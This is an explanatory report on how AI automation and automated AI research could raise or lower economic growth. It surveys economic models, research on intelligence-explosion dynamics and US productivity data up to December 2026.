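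Even full automation would not make growth explosive at once. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people invest 20 percent of output, capital is worth two and a half years' output, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. If machines did every task from 2030 and improved by 10 percent a year, as in the computer industry, growth would start at 13 percent a year and take about eleven years to reach 30 percent. If people invested 40 percent of output, growth would start at 21 percent and reach 30 percent in under five years. The willingness to invest, one of Moll and Imas's conditions, would then matter more than σ.

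Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) observes that the two groups remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs may be why. Jones and Tonetti start from seventy years of steadily advancing automation, while many technologists start from the past few years of AI progress, which has been fastest in computer work. If robots lag well behind, physical tasks will become the weak links, and how much AI adds will depend largely on σ. If robots follow within a decade or so, the slower of the two simulations will be badly wrong even if σ is 0.3.

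## Whether automating research removes the limit (2024 to 2026)

Even if robots lag and people still do most physical work, AI could change long-run growth by doing research. A shortage of researchers slows improvement in every kind of work, rather than just limiting the supply of one service, as a shortage of nurses does. If AI can do researchers' jobs, research input can grow while the human population shrinks.

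Preventing stagnation requires far less automation than making growth keep accelerating, because acceleration requires each improvement in AI to bring about a larger one. In Aghion and colleagues' model, automating 3 percent of the remaining research tasks each year was enough to sustain 2 percent growth with a constant number of researchers. If the number of researchers fell by 1 percent a year, the required rate rose to 3.5 percent. Most recent papers study the conditions for accelerating growth, but the obstacles they find could also stop AI from preventing stagnation.

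### Sectors that improve one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the paper, "explosive" growth means any growth whose rate keeps rising. Two loops can produce it. In the technological loop, sectors speed up one another's research. For example, better software helps people design chips, and better chips run more software. In the financing loop, discoveries raise output, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth accelerates if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

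In a simple example with two sectors, software and chips, AI does all the software research. The amount of AI labour is the product of software efficiency, chip speed and the number of chips. If 1 percent more research eventually makes software 0.8 percent more efficient, then a 1 percent increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of 0.8 percent, then 0.64 percent, and so on. These shrinking increases add up to 5 percent, including the first 1 percent.

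Now let AI do 5 percent of chip research as well, so that 1 percent more AI labour raises chip research by 0.05 percent. Bloom and colleagues' figure for chips, a β of 0.2, implies that 1 percent more research eventually makes chips 5 percent better. This adds 0.25 percent. Finally, let AI do 5 percent of the economy's ordinary work. Output rises by 0.05 percent, and people buy that many more chips. The condition for accelerating growth is

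software's return + (AI's share of chip research × chips' return) + AI's share of other work > 1

Here the sum is 0.8 + 0.25 + 0.05, or 1.1, so each round is larger than the last, although with software research alone the rounds would have shrunk.

| AI's share of chip research and other work | Software's return 0.5 | Software's return 0.8 | Software's return 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
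| 1% | 0.56 | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.80 |

In models with more sectors, economists use a matrix to record how strongly each technology or input speeds up the growth of every other one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the feedback loops, exceeds one.

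*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of software's return, with central values between 0.8 and 4. The chip figure is more doubtful, because it comes from decades of shrinking transistors, which cannot shrink forever. If chips' return were 1 instead of 5, the sum in the example would be 0.9, and growth would not accelerate.

Davidson and colleagues' simulation also automates all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere. Using trends in AI progress, it produces a singularity within six years, meaning that the equations reach infinity. The example above shows why so little automation outside software can matter, but it assumes that AI's 5 percent keeps its influence as AI labour becomes abundant. If σ is below one, the tasks AI already does matter less and less, and the 0.25 and the 0.05 shrink towards zero unless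 AI keeps taking over new tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. A singularity within six years therefore requires AI to finish automating software research and, if bottlenecks are strong, to move quickly into other work too.

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that a singularity would require the time per generation of AI to shrink towards zero. These models treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system takes time to design, train and put to work on its successor. If each generation takes six months, six years allow only twelve generations, and twelve finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Growth could still be faster than exponential without generation times shrinking towards zero, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it would become infinite anyway. Still,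 the time each generation takes is a reason not to take a date such as six years too literally, especially if a generation includes building a chip factory.

### AI that helps researchers without replacing them

Almeida and colleagues reached a much less dramatic conclusion in January 2024. In their main model, people remain essential to research, and AI makes them more productive. Knowledge comes in two kinds, AI algorithms and everything else:

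growth of general knowledge = (AI × general researchers)^0.8 / (general knowledge)^3.1

growth of AI = (general knowledge × AI researchers)^0.8 / AI^0.4

The 3.1 comes from Bloom and colleagues' work on the whole economy, and the 0.4 from their work on semiconductors. The loop from AI to general knowledge and back has a strength of (0.8/3.1) × (0.8/0.4), or 0.52. Because this is below one, growth eventually depends on the number of researchers. If that number rises by 1 percent a year, general knowledge grows 1.6 percent a year and AI 5.2 percent.

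Almeida and colleagues report growth of −1.6 and −5.2 percent when the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year. Their equations cannot produce negative growth, because the right-hand sides are always positive. Growth would instead fall towards zero, much as in Charles Jones's "Empty Planet" result.

Even in a model where people stay essential, AI could postpone stagnation for generations. In a simulation of such a model that uses official projections of the American population, growth surges for about ten years and then slows, but general knowledge is still growing at 2.6 percent a year at the end of the century.

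The model's pessimistic long-run result also depends heavily on its assumptions. If the exponent for AI were 0.2, Bloom and colleagues' published figure for chips, the loop's strength would be 1.03 and growth would accelerate. More importantly, the equations leave out AI's contribution to AI research, an omission that had become hard to defend by late 2026. If AI multiplied the work of AI researchers as it does that of other researchers, the second equation would contain AI raised to a positive power (0.8 − 0.4), and AI progress could accelerate without any help from the other sector. Almeida and colleagues set aside AI that could replace all human labour as science fiction.

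### Bottlenecks within a research project

AI might do most of a research project and still leave a few slow steps. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would make progress in that case. The laboratory uses AI wherever it costs less than people and moves the money it saves to wherever it helps most. With σ at one half, Jones's formula for progress, compared with a laboratory that uses only people, becomes

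speed-up = 1 / (γ/√C + 1 − γ)²

where γ is the share of tasks AI does, and C is how many times as much work a dollar buys from AI as from people on those tasks.

| Share of tasks AI does | AI 10 times as cost-effective | AI 100 times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 times as fast | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 4.2 times | 9.5 times | 16 times |
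| 90% | 6.8 times | 28 times | 100 times |

AI that does half the tasks perfectly speeds up progress less than AI that does three quarters of them modestly well. Returns to better AI also fall as it improves. When AI does half the tasks and is 100 times as cost-effective as people, the laboratory spends only 9 percent of its budget on it, so making AI 1 percent better speeds up progress by 0.09 percent. Jones offers this calculation as a way to measure what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the marginal returns to intelligence. An AI system far more intelligent than any scientist could have low returns in a field where most of the cost is in running experiments.

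### Why more capable AI is not enough

Ord notes that models like Davidson and colleagues' measure how efficiently AI runs, not how intelligent it is, so they describe an explosion of labour. Most such models also assume that many weak researchers can replace one strong researcher. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

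Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks, and doing the same task better counts as a gain in efficiency.

Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run AI equal to another 900. The table uses Tadepalli's formula, with σ at one half, to show how many human researchers would match the humans and AI combined.

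| Share of tasks AI can do | AI equal to 900 people | AI equal to 9,000 people | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 396 | 400 |
| 80% | 900 | 2,123 | 2,500 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 5,263 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 9,100 | 1,000,000 |

In the top row, ten times as much AI labour raises the total by only a tenth, because people still have to do half the tasks. In the first column, capability gains stop helping once AI can attempt 90 percent of tasks. The company then has the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, and letting AI attempt more tasks only spreads the same AI labour more thinly. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, those 1,000 make ever slower progress. Capability gains alone therefore cannot sustain progress. Efficiency gains increase the amount of AI labour, much as population growth increases the number of human researchers.

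AI progress can accelerate with a fixed number of people and chips only if each doubling of cumulative research at least doubles both efficiency and the research that would be possible with unlimited AI labour. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of cumulative research, barely above the threshold of one. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold.

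The estimated return for capability is 3.45. It relies on measurements of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time, made by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. That length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining work, and attributes just under half of the trend to better software. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If nothing else changed, this would raise capability's return to about 4.1, and efficiency would still be the constraint.

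Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them, and in another 37 percent only the efficiency condition failed. Tadepalli stresses that the inputs are too poor for the 49 percent to be read as a probability. Estimates of efficiency growth, for example, range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and it assumes that AI research never becomes fully automated, whereas Davidson and colleagues' simulation starts from full automation.

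Sustaining ordinary growth requires less than an intelligence explosion does. Tadepalli assumes a fixed number of chips because an intelligence explosion might happen too fast for anyone to build many more. Over decades, extra chips would add AI researchers just as efficiency gains do. If computing power grew by at least 6 percent a year, enough capability gains could sustain 2 percent growth even without better efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is now more than tripling each year.

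### How much research AI was doing by late 2026

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI's self-improvement was already self-sustaining. They calculated that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, to raise research productivity by 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still uncertain. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain from using AI, which comes to 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the gain per point was probably smaller.

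The average would not show a recent acceleration, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain per point would be 19 percent, above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to keep rising. Basil Halperin co-wrote both this paper and the one with the six-year simulation. The two are compatible because this paper estimates how strong the loop has been so far, while the other simulates what happens after software research is fully automated.

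AI's progress on individual research tasks is uneven. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally do better at optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Benchmark problems also differ from those that come up when a company trains a real model, so these results don't measure γ, the share of all research that AI does. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster. Checking a new model design takes more, and AI may help less with it.

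Choosing what to try next seemed likely to remain a task for people. Favaro and Clark, in a study published by Anthropic and cited by Cunningham and colleagues, compared Claude models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50 percent of the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. Other researchers disagree about how good AI's judgement is. Si and colleagues found that AI's research ideas were rated highly compared with people's, while Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both AI's research taste and how it carried out research. If AI's judgement keeps improving, it might also make better use of scarce computing power by choosing better experiments. Better judgement can't eliminate the need for experiments, though, and experiments in AI research are unusually quick and easy to check.

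### Medicine, energy and materials

Outside computing, researchers often have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. AI already helps them review earlier work, write code and come up with hypotheses, but somebody still has to test the hypotheses. A 2023 study by Ribeiro and colleagues, cited by Almeida and colleagues, found that AI took up more of bioscience researchers' time because they had to check and standardise data and prepare, repair and supervise laboratory robots. Better AI may since have taken over some of the checking. But in Benjamin Jones's model, when AI makes only some steps cheaper, the others take up a growing share of the budget.

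Cancer research involves many steps. Scientists must find a mutation that drives the disease, work out the structure and behaviour of the protein involved, find a compound that blocks it without serious side effects, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, helps with part of the second step. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews evidence of this benefit from Hill and Stein, who found that basic research increased on proteins whose structures had previously been unavailable.

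Suppose a drug company can run ten trials a year and one candidate in ten succeeds. A hundred extra candidates would not by themselves produce more drugs, but AI that raised the success rate to two in ten would double the number of new drugs. Better selection of candidates is therefore probably AI's most valuable contribution to medicine in the near future. The evidence so far is mixed. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, AI has accelerated drug discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and in firms with enough expertise to reject false leads.

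Materials should improve faster than medicine, at least at first. In 2023 a Google AI system predicted 2.2 million new materials. Researchers still have to make them and find out which are useful, but laboratories can test many samples at once, and a failed sample doesn't harm a patient. Energy would benefit from better materials too, and AI has already suggested molecules for batteries and solar cells. But power stations and grids take years to build and stay in use for decades, so even a sudden run of discoveries would reach most households slowly.

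Fields also differ in how much data AI can learn from. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, contrast biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where the anomalies that might lead to new theories are rare. They find that AI tools help more with design than with thinking of new questions.

Faster research might also be more cautious. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, but it also helps competitors overtake each invention sooner. Past a certain level of automation, firms may therefore prefer small, safe improvements, and in some simulations knowledge then grows more slowly. They cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. The narrowing is small compared with the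 rise in output, but more papers do not necessarily mean more useful knowledge.

Faster AI research will probably speed up medicine, energy and materials, but by much less than it speeds up AI itself. If half of research everywhere resisted automation, progress could become at most four times as fast with σ at one half. By the usual estimate, in which 1 percent more research eventually raises income by a third of a percent, this would make people about 59 percent richer in the long run. That is a large gain, but it would raise the level of income without raising its long-run growth rate. For AI to replace population growth as a lasting source of new ideas, the part of research that needs people would have to keep shrinking by 3 or 4 percent a year, halving about every twenty years. AI researchers may manage several halvings within a decade, but even the first will be hard in medicine if it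 requires learning whether a drug is safe without waiting to see how it affects patients.

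## How AI itself could lower growth (2012 to 2026)

The models discussed so far differ on how much AI would add to growth. A smaller group of economists has asked whether AI could reduce growth, even without causing a catastrophe. If it could, slowing AI would sacrifice less growth than the models of automated research imply.

Automation can lower wages without lowering growth. If machines produce more and their owners keep the gain, most people can become poorer while GDP per person rises. Some of the best-known warnings about automation are mainly about wages rather than growth.

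### Falling wages and saving

In Solow's model, people save the same share of all income, so moving income from workers to owners doesn't change total saving. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, assumed instead that people save only when young, out of their wages. The young do unskilled work, spend half their pay and invest the rest in machines and training. When old, they live on what the machines and skills earn, and they leave nothing to their children. Smarter machines can do more of the unskilled work, so young people's wages fall. They then save less, and the next generation has fewer machines and skills to work with.

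In their numerical example, machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive.

| | Before | When machines improve | One generation later | Two generations later and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of a young worker | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Machines and skills | 2.55 | 2.55 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 22.7 |

Output nearly triples at first, because the old had already invested when wages were high. It then falls for two generations but settles 25 percent above where it started. Wages end up 60 percent lower. People consume about 1 unit when young, down from 2.6, and about 21 when old, up from 13. By the measure Sachs and Kotlikoff use, this leaves each new generation worse off over its lifetime than those born before the change.

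Wages fall in this model only if machines replace unskilled workers easily enough. In the example, skilled work receives 40 percent of income, and the elasticity of substitution between skilled work and everything else is one. For wages to fall, the elasticity between machines and unskilled workers must then exceed 2.5. Sachs and Kotlikoff assumed it was infinite. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole are below one, though AI that can do an entire job alone might be a much closer substitute for the people who do that job.

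Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, found conditions under which output ends up lower. In their model, programmers write code that remains useful for years. When code starts to last longer, programmers' pay rises at first, but the growing stock of old code eventually competes with new work. For example, once a chess program can beat every human, few people will pay for a better one. If the young save 20 percent of their income, national income rises 7.8 percent and then settles 4.2 percent below its starting level, with 65 percent less physical capital. If they save 85 percent, it settles 16.8 percent above its starting level. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so even the bad case is a small fall in the level of income, spread over more than a century. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, found cases in which small improvements in robots hurt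 later generations but large ones helped them.

In a Solow-style economy, robots that do exactly what workers do can produce lasting growth without any technical progress. Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, show that such robots produce no lasting growth when people save only out of wages. Investors buy robots until robots earn the same return as other machines. This fixes the ratio of other machines to labour, counting robots as labour, and therefore the wage. Each generation saves the same share of the same wage, so capital per person stays constant. Long-run growth then comes only from better technology.

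Gasteiger and Prettner wanted to show how much depends on assumptions about who saves, and they do not expect stagnation. In one version of their model, parents also leave bequests. Growth still stops, but one unit invested in that version returns only about half a unit a generation later. By the same equations, wealth would grow without limit if a unit returned more than about 2.7 units over 25 years, or roughly 4 percent a year. That does not seem a high return in a world of very productive robots. Owners of capital also tend to save a larger share of their income than workers do, so a lasting shortage of saving looks unlikely.

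Policy could prevent one in any case. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, the government takes about a fifth of the machines from the old when productivity jumps, maintains that number, and pays their earnings to each new generation of young people. The young can then save more than before, and every generation gains. (The published table repeats the output figures from the case without this policy, but the machines and skills it lists imply output of about 81, more than four times the starting level.) Gasteiger and Prettner's robot tax, even at the best rate, raises output per worker by well under 1 percent and cannot restart growth. Benzell and colleagues warn that restricting the supply of labour or weakening intellectual property could make matters worse.

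### Customers without wages

Writers such as Martin Ford and Jaron Lanier have argued that mass automation would shrink the economy by leaving most people without money to spend. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (2026), Imas worked out the conditions this would require.

In his example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20. Workers get 60 percent of income, so on average people spend 62 cents. They also spend a baseline amount of 38, whatever their income. Firms produce only what people buy, which gives

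output = baseline spending / (1 − average share spent) = 38 / 0.38 = 100

Now AI cuts workers' share of income to 5 percent, and average spending out of an extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

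The same arithmetic gives implausible results for smaller changes. With baseline spending at 40, output would fall as soon as workers' share dropped below 57 percent. In Nordhaus's figures, workers' share of American income fell by more than that after 2000, but the economy still grew.

This version of the model leaves out investment, which is central to the standard reply. Owners who don't spend their income can lend it to firms that build machines. If owners want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates fall until the two match, and a central bank can speed this up. Falling prices also let people buy more with the money they have. The reply fails if interest rates cannot fall far enough, for example because people would rather hold cash than accept a negative return. In Imas's version with investment, keeping output at 100 would require firms to invest more than half of that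 output, up from 15 percent. If firms won't invest that much, output falls to about 37.

Investing half of output would be far above normal, but full automation would also create far more opportunities to invest. In the earlier calculation of full automation from 2030, growth started at 21 percent a year with 40 percent of output invested. High saving can cause a slump or a boom, depending on whether firms expect to find customers.

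For output to shrink, owners would also have to run out of things they want to buy. Artificial light became about 40,000 times cheaper between 1800 and the 1990s. People didn't buy 40,000 times as much of it, but they found new things to spend money on, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. Governments could also give everyone a share of capital income, as Alaska does with its oil fund. Imas thinks output will probably not shrink, because that would require near-total automation, owners who want nothing more and governments that don't respond, all at once. But he expects weak demand to push growth towards the low end of forecasts.

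The saving and demand arguments also conflict. Output falls in Benzell and colleagues' model because people with capital income save too little of it, and in Imas's because they save too much. Both could be right about different economies, but they cannot simply be counted together as two reasons to expect decline.

### Filtering out useful ideas

AI that made discovery harder could do more lasting damage, since long-run growth depends on new technology. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model research in two steps. AI condenses what is already known, and people then combine the condensed knowledge into new ideas:

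refined knowledge = existing knowledge / level of AI

Researchers have few ideas to combine when they receive too little refined knowledge, and they cannot absorb it all when they receive too much. Better AI relieves the overload, but it also discards information that would have been useful later. For example, engineers first designed grooved surfaces for space shuttle runways, and others later used them to make highways less slippery. A specialised AI tool for road design might have filtered out the runway research.

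In a middle range, which Mi and colleagues call the "AI trap", faster AI progress lowers research productivity but raises long-run growth. The long-run growth rate equals the growth rate of AI divided by a constant, ν, which measures how quickly knowledge accumulates as technology improves. Researchers can keep up only if AI improves as fast as knowledge accumulates. In the trap, the economy makes up for researchers' lower productivity by employing more of them.

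This model of how AI can harm research therefore implies that halving the pace of AI progress would halve long-run growth, and that halting it would eventually end growth. But this follows from assuming that only AI can relieve the overload, whereas researchers coped with growing knowledge for centuries by specialising, working in teams and writing textbooks. Mi and colleagues also assume that AI never has original ideas, which looks doubtful given the research it was already doing by 2026.

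Few studies have measured whether AI narrows science. AI works best where data are plentiful, which may draw researchers to subjects that others have already explored, and people who use similar tools may settle on similar ideas. The broadest study, mentioned earlier, found a slight narrowing of topics. But scientists who adopt AI may differ in other ways from those who don't, and the range of topics doesn't measure how many discoveries the world has lost. AlphaFold, by contrast, seems to have broadened basic research on proteins.

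Theory doesn't settle the direction either. In the main simulation by Bazzichi and colleagues, firms start to choose safer projects once AI does about 80 percent of research tasks, but knowledge keeps growing faster because innovations arrive more often. In a second simulation, where bold innovations create more openings for competitors, firms start to choose safer projects at about 25 percent, and growth peaks when AI does around 70 percent of the tasks. Joshua Gans, whose models they review, finds nearly the reverse, that weak AI encourages incremental research and only highly capable AI encourages exploration. That exploration can slow growth because it leaves wider gaps between the things researchers know.

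### Shared knowledge and its upkeep

People also produce knowledge without setting out to do research. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who works through a difficult case, learns what is wrong with one patient and adds a little to what medicine knows. The doctor has no reason to count the benefit to medicine. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, show how AI could destroy that benefit. Good AI advice reduces the reward for working a problem out, so people make less effort and contribute less to general knowledge. Effort is then even less rewarding, because there is less general knowledge to build on. In the worst case, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though AI still gives accurate advice about individual cases.

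Knowledge collapses only if AI advice passes a certain level of accuracy, people cut their effort sharply in response, and AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate useful data, some knowledge survives even if people stop trying. AI that can do research should add more. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model also leaves out overlapping generations and differences between people, and that including them would change its results about when knowledge is stable.

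Acemoglu and colleagues point to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, which lost activity as people turned to AI. Wikipedia seems to have had fewer readers and new articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. This is good evidence that people contribute less to public sources when AI can answer their questions privately. It is weaker evidence that people know less, and we can infer little from it about GDP, which the model does not include.

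A summary from the MIT Stone Center nevertheless recommends a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn would also protect knowledge, without making anyone's advice worse. The design of AI systems may matter too. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing several specialised systems with a single global one worsens learning about at least one part of what people want to know.

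Some knowledge is never written down, and people learn it by working beside someone who has it. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) argues that automating junior work could slow the spread of such knowledge and lower the growth rate itself. In his model, novices learn the skills of the expert they work for and later become experts themselves.

In a simplified version, there are as many experts as novices, and each expert who takes on novices needs four. Only the best quarter of experts therefore take on novices, and the whole next generation learns from them. The version also assumes that one expert in *x*² is at least *x* times as skilled as the weakest. Everyone in the best quarter is then at least twice as skilled as the weakest, so skills double every generation. If automation means that each expert needs only three novices, the best third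 of experts take them on, and skills rise by 73 percent instead. With 30-year generations, growth falls from 2.3 to 1.8 percent a year. Output still jumps when firms adopt the machines, and every novice still has a job.

Automation could have the opposite effect if it saved the best experts enough time to supervise more people. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, since young workers in occupations exposed to AI have fared worse than others. For growth to stay lower, AI would have to remain good enough to replace novices but not good enough to replace or teach experts, probably for decades. That seems unlikely if AI keeps improving at its recent pace, but the problem could last longer if progress stalled at that level. Nobody has yet tracked which experts the displaced novices end up working for.

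## What the economy shows by December 2026

AI systems are improving far faster than the economy. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. American output per hour of work rose 2.4 percent over the latest year.

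Nobody knows how to convert one of these numbers into the other, and the first is less certain than it looks. METR (2026) had earlier found that time horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January 2026 version of its test and estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

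Equal multiples in time horizon can also represent different gains in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so the recent gains are, if anything, more impressive than the earlier ones.

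A more serious problem is that METR's tasks may not resemble ordinary work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On those figures, the agents' horizon in real research is probably around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27. Using a stricter standard of 80 percent success, the writer Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google sees. Even so, OpenAI's estimated success rate doubled in seven months, which is very fast by the standards of economic statistics.

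### Output and productivity

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A separate measure, which adds up incomes instead of spending, grew 4.4 percent. But growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth.

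Productivity is a better guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Over the year it rose 2.4 percent. The next table combines the bureau's figures with those in the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, which cover a slightly wider group of businesses.

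| Period | Growth in output per hour, percent a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2 | BLS |
| 1996 to 2004 | 3.3 | San Francisco Fed |
| 2005 to 2022 | 1.5 | San Francisco Fed |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 | BLS |
| Start of 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | San Francisco Fed |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 | BLS |

Productivity growth has recovered from the weak years before the pandemic to roughly its post-war average, but remains well below the pace of the computer boom. It did not speed up during 2026. Fleming, in *Q1 2026*, reported growth of 2.9 percent over the year to the first quarter, and the latest figure is half a point lower.

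The strongest evidence for a boom comes from corporations outside finance. Their output per hour rose 5.0 percent over the year, and their profit per unit of output rose 18.7 percent. But manufacturing productivity fell slightly. Workers' share of nonfarm business output dropped to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation could cause such a drop, but Nordhaus found that the share was already falling long before generative AI.

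An AI effect of the size most economists expect would be hard to find in these data. The preliminary figure for productivity growth over the year, in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 percentage points lower than the revised one. That revision is more than four times Acemoglu's estimate of what AI adds to annual productivity growth, and nearly half of Aghion and Bunel's.

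### What remains after subtracting capital

Output per hour also rises when people have more equipment, or when firms use existing equipment more intensively. A restaurant that fills its empty tables serves more meals with the same cooks and ovens, without any new technology. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series subtracts the effect of additional equipment, and its cyclically adjusted version also subtracts an estimate of the effect of more intensive use. The adjustment is rough because it omits corrections for imperfect competition and for shifts between industries, which need more detailed data than are available quarterly.

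The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* describes TFP growth as relatively modest over the years in which output per hour made solid gains. The bank's September 2026 outlook attributes part of those gains to investment and heavier use of capacity. A lasting revival in productivity growth would need faster TFP growth, which has not yet clearly appeared. A revival could still be under way, since economists recognised the surge of the 1990s only when it was well advanced.

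### Building AI and using it

AI adds to measured growth in two ways. Company spending on data centres and chips counts towards GDP immediately. People who use AI may also produce more, and any extra output counts when they produce it.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, found that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts put it at $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 forecast equals about 2.4 percent of American GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5 percent for investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. They also cite an estimate by Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI investment produced 0.4 percentage points, or about a fifth, of the 2.2 percent growth in GDP over the year to the end of 2025. They add that corporate investment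 in equipment would have shrunk without AI.

They do not say whether this estimate deducts imports, which makes a great difference. GDP counts only what a country produces. When a company imports a server for $100,000, investment and imports both rise by $100,000. Statisticians subtract imports, so GDP stays the same. The table divides the yearly increase in the five companies' spending by the previous year's GDP, then deducts different shares for imports.

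| Share of the extra spending that goes on imports | Points added to growth in 2025 | Points added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Half | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Three quarters | 0.1 | 0.3 |

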